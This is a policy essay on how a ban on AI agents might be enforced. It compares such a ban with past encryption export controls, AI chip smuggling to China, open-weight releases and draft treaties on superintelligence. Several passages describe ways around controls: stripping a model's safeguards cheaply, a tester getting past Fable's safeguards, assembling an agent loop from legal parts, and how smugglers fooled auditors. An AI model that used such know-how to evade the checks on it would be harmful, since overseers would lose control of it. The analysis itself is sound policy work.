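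In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, discovered that the check was only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average and less than an hour. The call would then work normally, but the block would be useless to the police. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, called this the final death blow to the chip. It might have failed anyway, since few customers wanted a telephone whose encryption key was held by the American government.

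### When is code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining how it worked. The State Department refused to let him publish either. Bernstein sued, and a federal court ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In 1999 two of the three judges who heard the appeal agreed, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in code much as economists do in graphs. Their ruling did not cover object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

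This ruling has no legal force. Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing. Other courts have still followed its reasoning. In 2001, one agreed that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. American free-speech law therefore makes it harder to ban code but does not rule out a ban.

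### Why the controls ended

In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the munitions rules, officials could block a foreign sale even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. The Commerce Department's rules took foreign supply into account, which gave companies a much better argument for approval. Officials later allowed exports with longer keys if companies kept copies of the keys for the police, then dropped that condition. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would end nearly all export limits on retail encryption products, and the new rules came out in January 2000.

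Foreign competition made the controls hard to defend. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, recalled that the government had once argued that no encryption products existed outside the United States and then, after studies found hundreds, that the foreign products were no good.

American companies also lost sales because of the controls. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and experts projected billions of dollars in losses. As shopping and banking moved online, businesses that had never cared about cryptography began to need it.

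The courts probably mattered less. The appeal judges ruled for Bernstein only four months before the White House announcement, so fear of a final defeat may have led the government to act sooner. But it had started relaxing the controls three years earlier. The business case for encryption was strong enough that even the terrorist attacks of 2001 did not bring the controls back, as Diffie and Landau argued in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*.

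Under a worldwide ban on AI agents, companies would face less foreign competition, because other countries would have the same rule. But if even one country with capable developers stayed out, companies elsewhere could argue, as American software firms did in the 1990s, that the rule was making them lose sales to foreign competitors.

### Did the controls delay everyday encryption?

The controls failed to keep strong encryption away from determined foreigners. But Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, thought the controls had been "remarkably effective" at reducing its use, even inside the United States, where it was legal. A company could make a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, but two versions cost more to make, they had to work with each other, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the inferior one. As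 a result, many Americans also got weak encryption or none at all.

Delaying the spread of encryption helped the intelligence agencies. Their equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, which is easier when most messages are readable and the few encrypted ones stand out. In 2000, only a tiny share of the world's communications was encrypted.

Some of that delay had other causes. Diffie and Landau also blamed technical difficulty and the expense of setting up encryption before many other people used it. Apple didn't announce that it would encrypt iPhones by default until 2014, long after the controls had ended. The controls probably still helped delay a mass market for several years, but they came nowhere near preventing all use of encryption. A ban on agent software might similarly keep agents out of popular products while skilled users ran their own.

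### Weak keys that outlived the law

The weak versions caused trouble long after the controls ended. Websites in the 1990s had to accept export-grade keys so that foreign browsers could connect, and much of their software still accepted them twenty years later. In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, in which someone who intercepts a connection tricks the browser and the website into using one of these keys. Breaking the key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing power. Roughly a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's. A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited remaining support for export-grade encryption in another method of agreeing on keys, and about 8 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable.

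Governments enforcing a ban on AI agents might want developers to give officials a way to inspect or stop AI models, such as a hidden command. Criminals could learn to use the same command, and it might remain in old software for decades.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Governments can act much faster when software stays on one company's computers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a fragile truce.

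A former White House official said a trusted company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use the model as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government did not explain why it singled out one company.

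It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model itself. The Commerce Department could reply that people can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. An agent ban would not depend on this argument, because legislators could forbid running an agent whether or not anyone exported it.

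Anthropic blocked its lawful American customers because it could not separate them from the foreign ones. A company ordered to stop agents could have similar difficulty telling which long chains of requests come from agents, and might block many lawful AI services to be safe.

The government has since asked developers to follow a "voluntary" framework for their most advanced models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that developers have no real choice. As of October, the framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

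### Models that nobody can recall

An order like the one in June would have little effect on open weights, the trained parameters of an AI model that a developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released a freely licensed coding model the same week as the order, and that its competitor Z.ai published the weights of another within days. Neither release proved that Chinese models were as good as Mythos, but the American government could not withdraw either one.

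The gap later narrowed, at least in hacking. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited this finding in a November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees added that anyone could remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A rule that open models must refuse to act as agents would therefore stop only users unwilling to spend that much.

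The two committees worried mainly about dependence on China. They found that American companies from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

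Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. AI models would be harder to find than that equipment, because a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

Governments could still stop new releases. Few developers can afford to train a leading model, so officials would know whom to watch. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that both Washington and Beijing were considering restrictions. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an American rule from January 2025 controlled some private weights but exempted published ones. The government rescinded the rule that May.

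Industry is resisting, as it did in the 1990s. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who run their own models need chips.

American courts might also object to a ban on publishing weights on free-speech grounds. Rozenshtein argued that weights deserve less protection than source code because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. Another Lawfare article warned legislators that laws on AI systems could fail under strict US free-speech rules. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would build free-speech safeguards into any licensing system either way. Courts usually expect a system that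 licenses speech to have clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal.

### Building an agent from legal parts

Even if governments controlled which models people could download, a permitted model could become part of a forbidden agent. The Star's *China steals a march on US in tech title race* (2025) describes agents as programs that use chatbots to complete online tasks. The program around the model can be very simple:

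1. It stores the user's goal, a list of available tools such as email or a web browser, and a record of what has happened so far.
2. It sends all this to the model and asks for the next action.
3. It carries out the action, for example by sending the email that the model has written.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to the second step, until the model reports that the goal is complete.

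Each request is a bounded task, but the program carries out every answer and asks for the next one without a person's approval, which makes the model part of an agent. A competent programmer could write a basic version of perhaps a hundred lines in an afternoon, or a legal coding service could write it. Better versions, which manage the record more carefully and recover from mistakes, take more work to write, but programmers can share them as easily as Zimmermann shared PGP.

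Investigators would struggle to police this program. It fits in an email, and parts of it look like the ordinary software that companies use to send invoices or update databases. It is also source code that people can read, so in the United States it has a stronger claim to free-speech protection than the weights do. Prosecutors would have an easier case against someone who ran the program than against someone who published it.

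The parts may also come from fields where such tools are legal. In September and October an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to press reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tool ran on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

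### The hardware it needs

PGP ran on any home computer, but the largest AI models do not. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running one copy of the model takes at least seven. People cannot copy chips the way they copy software, and a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights, but only at chokepoints such as the chip supply.

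However, a company could easily afford that much hardware, even though it is expensive for a hobbyist. Renting seven chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $150,000 a year, while the illustrative firm with 100 employees gained $1.75 million a year from illegal agents. Hardware controls would be more effective against someone who wanted to train a new model or run thousands of agents at once, because both require far more chips.

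Smaller models need no special hardware. Willison (2026), a programmer, runs an open model with 27 billion parameters on a laptop. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* argues that open weights and better programs for coordinating agents make controls on chips alone less effective. If such programs get more work out of each model, people will need less hardware to build a useful agent.

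If governments stopped new releases but allowed AI services to keep improving, firms would have less reason over time to use old models. The best legal service might eventually save a firm more than an agent built on a model from 2026. A criminal who wanted an agent to break into banks would still have a use for the old model, unless the banks had improved their defences.

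## How well have export controls kept AI chips out of China?

Chips can't be copied the way software can, so they ought to be easier to control. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The controls have probably left China with less computing power than it wanted, but by the end of 2025 smugglers had supplied perhaps a third of the computing power it had.

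### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, has tightened and loosened them several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips need a licence for China |
| October 2023 | The limits become stricter and cover more chips |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing chips worldwide |
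| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to stay within the limits, also needs a licence |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The government lifts the restrictions on the H20 |
| December 2025 | The government announces looser rules for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the rental of chips abroad to Chinese companies |

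Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, pointed out that the US loosened its controls on some AI chips in December 2025, one day before prosecutors announced a large smuggling case involving some of those chips. Licences have also gone to doubtful buyers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm with an apparently vacant office in Beijing and owners linked to a fund on the department's blacklist.

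The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might send them on to China. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Some of these buyers will need monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found Chinese-owned firms based in the United States had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

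China does not accept these controls, so they are not a prohibition regime in Nadelmann's sense. Selling a smuggled chip is legal there. In GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters who met buyers, middlemen and repairers in China described the trade as "just a market". American enforcers therefore have to stop the chips before they reach China.

### How much got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of the smuggling, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the processing capacity of an Nvidia H100, so a more powerful chip counts as more than one.

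The central estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3 per cent of the world's AI total and about a third of China's. That is roughly as much as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by buying chips legally or making its own. Smuggled chips could therefore make up anywhere from a fifth to more than half of China's total.

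Epoch reached this estimate in two ways. The first counts diversions, meaning chips that left the legal supply chain on their way to smugglers. The diverted or missing chips in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine tenths of that total. One involves servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, and the other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore whose data centres seem to hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported.

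Some of these allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch reduced the total. It then had to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found about 25 per cent of diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent. Suppose that, after the reductions, 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China. The assumed detection rate then largely decides the answer:

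| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 160,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Epoch based its 25 per cent detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argued that investigators find a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illegal trades, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But no direct evidence shows which rate is right. The diversion method gives a central estimate of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

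The second method estimates resale inside China, where sellers must be visible enough for customers to find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found a similar number. One seller described a single order of 2,000 chips. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000, then added chips that companies obtain outside the market. This gives about 700,000 chips, with an even wider range than the first method. Combining the two methods narrows the uncertainty, but both depend heavily on press reports and count some of the same chips.

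Earlier estimates were lower but well within Epoch's range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist studied smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Aqib Zakaria then extended their work to 2025 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics:

| H100-equivalents smuggled | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
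| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Each total comes from a simulation, so it differs slightly from the sum of the two yearly figures. Roughly half of the gap comes from the number of chips, which Epoch put at 466,000 over the two years and the earlier studies put at about 378,000. The rest comes from the kind of chip, since Epoch thought about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newest generation, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more were older H100s. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. An error in CNAS's assumptions would therefore affect all three.

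### Dummy servers

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, with charges against a co-founder of Supermicro, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the scheme allegedly worked:

1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Supermicro and claimed that it would use them itself. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
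2. Supermicro delivered the servers to that company, often by way of Taiwan.
3. A shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. In about three weeks in the spring of 2025, servers worth at least $510 million made the journey.
4. When Supermicro's auditors came to check, the conspirators showed them thousands of dummy servers, which looked real but did not work.

In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer was due to inspect the same warehouse. A security camera recorded the broker, Ting-Wei Sun, and another man loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them to the dummies. Prosecutors allege that Sun then answered the officer's questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

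Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. The sales manager lives in Taiwan and remains at large. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Supermicro is not a defendant and that the company said in August its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

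Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation in Texas, was smaller but produced convictions sooner. Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Investigators seized chips worth more than $50 million, and Epoch counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China. Prosecutors also charged two other men. Workers for one of them allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

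In Florida, four people allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a property company that never took part in a property deal. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that 400 older A100 chips reached China before the authorities stopped two further shipments. In the most recent large case, in October 2026, the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian computer company for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. The servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Kovar (2026) in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

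In most of these cases, the authorities detected the smuggling but did not intercept the chips. Prosecutors say the Supermicro conspiracy began in about October 2023, and most of the servers had gone by the time of the arrests nearly two and a half years later. Private companies sometimes did better. In 2023 three people allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million through fake buyers in Thailand, but one company's compliance checks blocked the sale. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that a second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

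### Why smuggling pays

Epoch estimates that smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one reported deal, chips that cost $50 million sold for $103 million. By the earlier price formula, a smuggler with no other costs could break even while losing a third of shipments if the chips sell for 1.5 times the manufacturer's price, or half if they sell for twice that price.

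Buyers had good reason to pay the premium because the legal substitute was poor. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s with the combined processing capacity of about 220,000 H100s, or around $82,000 per H100-equivalent. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so even at twice that price they were less than half as expensive as H20s. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because the chip has plenty of fast memory and runs finished models better than its processing capacity suggests. But it shows how a weak legal product can make smuggling attractive.

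The maximum penalties are severe. Each violation of the export law carries up to 20 years in prison, and Hsu's company could be fined twice its gross gain. But a smuggler who makes $50 million from a successful shipment and would lose $100 million if caught is deterred only if the chance of detection is at least 33 per cent. Epoch's central assumption was 25 per cent, and that includes cases that journalists uncovered and that may never be punished. A front company with no assets wouldn't pay the fine, so deterrence depends mostly on the threat of prison, which means little to people who stay beyond the reach of American courts.

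Established companies have more to lose. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of equipment to China. If the company made a 30 per cent profit on those sales, or $38 million, a 13 per cent chance of being caught should have been enough to deter it.

### Renting instead of smuggling

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them. A company in Shanghai could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send its data there over the internet and get back a trained model. American rules generally allowed this until November 2026, except for certain banned uses and blacklisted customers. This was regulatory arbitrage, because the rules restricted where chips could go much more than who could use them. Epoch's estimate leaves out this rented computing power, so it understates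 how much American technology Chinese companies were using.

The new rule is meant to close this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have a parent company there. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The government also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

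The rule still leaves gaps. The threshold for "significant" computing power equals about 760 H100s at one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a customer could stay below it by renting smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos to users, and officials would need to check that exempt chips are used for nothing else. Because the rule also depends on what the exporter knows, a careless exporter has a reason not to ask questions.

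A threshold of 760 chips makes sense for a government that wants to stop rivals from training the most advanced models, but it would be far too high for a ban on running agents. One copy of a very large model needs at least seven H100s, so 760 could hold more than 100 copies.

### A small agency and a powerful industry

BIS is small for the task. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the agency for the 2027 fiscal year, which Gerut reports would double the workforce devoted to export controls. That budget would still be less than the value of the servers that allegedly went from one company to China in three weeks. BIS also polices exports to Russia and exports of many goods besides AI chips.

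The Commerce Department's willingness to enforce the controls is also in doubt. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) says the November rule followed reports that the department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are now asking whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation.

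Technology could take over some of the inspectors' work. The proposed Chip Security Act, one of several bills on chip controls in Congress this year, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. One method is to time a signal. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a challenge that can be answered only with a secret key stored inside the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within four milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A dummy server could not answer the challenge. A smuggler could disconnect the real chip from the internet, but the missing replies would give inspectors a reason to visit.

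Chip makers have resisted many of the controls. The AI Diffusion Rule collapsed amid protests from the industry and allied governments. Nvidia has long argued that restrictions mainly help its Chinese competitors, and it loses sales to them whenever the government tightens the rules.

These firms also profit from the sales they are expected to prevent. A manufacturer earns the full price of every chip a smuggler buys, whereas a bank earns only a small fee from a launderer's deposits. In November 2026, 15 national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence that they were diverting chips, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia told Gerut that its checks had led to prosecutions and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

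### Did the controls fail?

How well the controls have worked depends on what they were supposed to do. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's computing power and 3 per cent of the world's, China had about 9 per cent of the world total and would have had about 6 per cent without them. On those figures, smuggling increased China's capacity by half but left it far behind the United States.

Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought without the controls. The high resale price suggests that buyers wanted more than they could get. But China caused some of the shortage itself by restricting imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. The controls also made it slower and riskier to assemble a large number of chips in one place, an effect that chip totals don't capture.

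However, the controls have probably helped China's own chip industry. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI servers fell from roughly 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2025, while Chinese makers reached 41 per cent, according to Mills. China was already trying to build up that industry, so the controls do not explain the whole change. If Chinese factories eventually make enough good chips, American controls will do little to limit China's supply.

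Export controls have had some success in reducing China's computing power. They did not prevent a mass market, because dozens of sellers offered the chips online, and they failed completely by the standard of preventing every instance. The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could hold more than 90,000 copies of a model that needs seven H100s. Even if only 290,000 were smuggled, the low estimate, they could hold about 40,000 copies.

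A worldwide ban on AI agents would have some advantages over these controls. If China joined, sellers there could no longer advertise openly, and if Malaysia and its neighbours joined, there would be fewer places to rent chips for illegal work. But the controls only have to keep chips away from certain customers, whereas AI services that remained legal under a ban would need the same chips as the banned agents. Most people tempted to run an agent would already own or rent suitable hardware legally, and a location check would confirm only that the hardware was where it should be.

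Making chips more expensive would not stop firms from using illegal agents either. If controls doubled the $150,000 a year that the illustrative firm would pay to rent seven H100s, its gain from using them would fall by less than a tenth.

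## How much enforcement would a ban on AI agents need?

The same chips can run illegal agents and legal services, so besides controlling chips, enforcers would have to inspect firms that own or rent them lawfully. The number of inspections needed depends on how much a firm gains by cheating, how much it loses if caught, and how often an inspection uncovers a hidden agent.

### Turning a probability into inspections

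The illustrative firm with 100 employees gained $1.75 million a year from illegal agents. If the penalty equals that gain, the threshold formula implies that the firm will obey only when its chance of being caught is above 50 per cent. A penalty ten times the gain lowers the threshold to about 9 per cent.

Suppose the ban covers 100,000 such firms, each inspection costs $20,000, and an inspector who visits a cheating firm finds its agents half the time. These figures are guesses, since nobody has yet inspected firms for agents, but they show how the effort grows with the value of agents:

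| Gain from evasion per year | Penalty | Detection probability needed | Inspections per firm per year | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 million | $17.5 million | 9% | 0.18 | $0.4 billion |
| $0.25 million | $1.75 million | 12.5% | 0.25 | $0.5 billion |
| $1.75 million | $1.75 million | 50% | 1 | $2 billion |
| $17.5 million | $1.75 million | 91% | 4 | $8 billion |

If agents became ten times as valuable and the penalty stayed the same, each firm would need four inspections a year instead of one, because three would still miss the agents one time in eight. If legislators raised the penalty in proportion, one inspection a year would still be enough, at least until the penalty exceeded what the firm owned. If each inspector made 25 visits a year, visiting every firm once a year would take 4,000 inspectors, nearly as many people as the Prohibition service employed in 1930.

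A leading laboratory has more to gain. If its lead over competitors made illegal agents worth $10 billion a year and the penalty was $1 billion, the threshold would be about 91 per cent. But there are few such laboratories, so governments could afford to watch them constantly. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. Keeping two at each of 20 AI laboratories would cost $40 million a year if each inspector cost $1 million a year.

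A laboratory that used agents to invent a better training method would keep that gain even if inspectors caught it, so a $1 billion penalty would not deter it. Legislators would need a penalty above $10 billion, prison terms that executives feared, or inspectors who could stop the work before it produced anything.

### When one success is too many

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts a year and 99 per cent interception, about ten attempts succeed, and the chance of stopping every attempt is about 0.004 per cent. Deterrence can improve that chance as much as better interception can. If heavy penalties cut the number of attempts to ten a year, the same interception rate would give a 90 per cent chance of a year without a success. But a ban may have to last for decades, and at 90 per cent a year, the chance of 20 years without a success is only 12 per cent.

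Ten successful violations of a ban may be tolerable if the harm depends on scale, but not if a single system could do irreversible damage. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect such damage from superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons probably kept the number of nuclear states low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. Scher and colleagues argue that even one such failure would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence.

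Enforcers might therefore tolerate some firms that secretly run old models to write sales emails, and focus on the few groups that could build something more powerful. This works only if the agents people can already build cannot cause a catastrophe, and the hacking abilities of recent open models make that less certain.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty with the most detailed enforcement terms of the recent proposals. It would restrict how developers train AI but let people keep using existing models. Training that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times that limit to train its V3 model. Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

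Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre and interview AI researchers. Governments would offer informers asylum.

A country that suspected a hidden site could request an inspection. If a council approved the request unanimously, the host would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil, much as the Soviet Union kept observers off its whaling ships. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft encourages both countries to use.

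The council's members would fund the regular budget, so the two countries would share the cost at first. Governments might also buy chips from small owners or subsidise their electricity in monitored facilities. Each country would punish its own violators. A country that broke the treaty could face sanctions or have to surrender its chips, and as a last resort other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres. These threats would be weaker against the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

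Leaving the ban would be much harder than leaving the whaling commission was for Japan. A country would have to give a year's notice, then hand over or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

Small clusters of chips are hard to find, and the draft's timetable reflects this. Authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by the tenth day and clusters of 100 by the hundredth. Clusters of 16 would take until the second year, well past the treaty's deadline of 120 days. Better training methods would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so training that takes 16 chips now would take about two chips two years from now. The draft therefore also forbids research into more efficient training.

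A ban on agents would need even closer inspection. Someone could run two copies of a model that needs seven H100s without exceeding the 16-chip limit. Training is also easier to recognise than use, because it requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors could require cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for a model to answer requests, but no cable speed would block agents while allowing other AI services. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on how people run models would be more invasive and that it is unclear how hard this monitoring would be.

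*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules on using AI at large scale as well as on developing it. It focuses on technical methods rather than budgets or penalties. It considers checks built into the chips, checks outside them such as network taps and power sensors, and checks that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could also re-run a sample of the work a data centre had declared and compare the results. That could confirm that a model gave a certain answer, but not whether a program on another computer acted on the answer and sent the next request.

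### Limits that laboratories would set themselves

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed looser restrictions, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Laboratories could exceed each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The paper suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores mean better predictions.

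Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to violators. It is therefore also unclear who would pay for the checks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that each laboratory adopt the limits itself. Under that approach, enforcement would depend on the laboratories keeping their own promises.

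Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that capping it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the score does not cover. Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* supports the first objection. Among open models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and developers would put more effort into whatever it left out.

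A perplexity limit could keep illegal agents from becoming much stronger, but it would not help detect them, because the same model, with the same perplexity score, can power either a service or an agent.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a scheme closer to what an agent ban would need, although it is meant to slow research. Each AI company would log all its computing, including who started each job and whether that was an agent. The company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. False reports would eventually carry the same legal liability as false financial statements.

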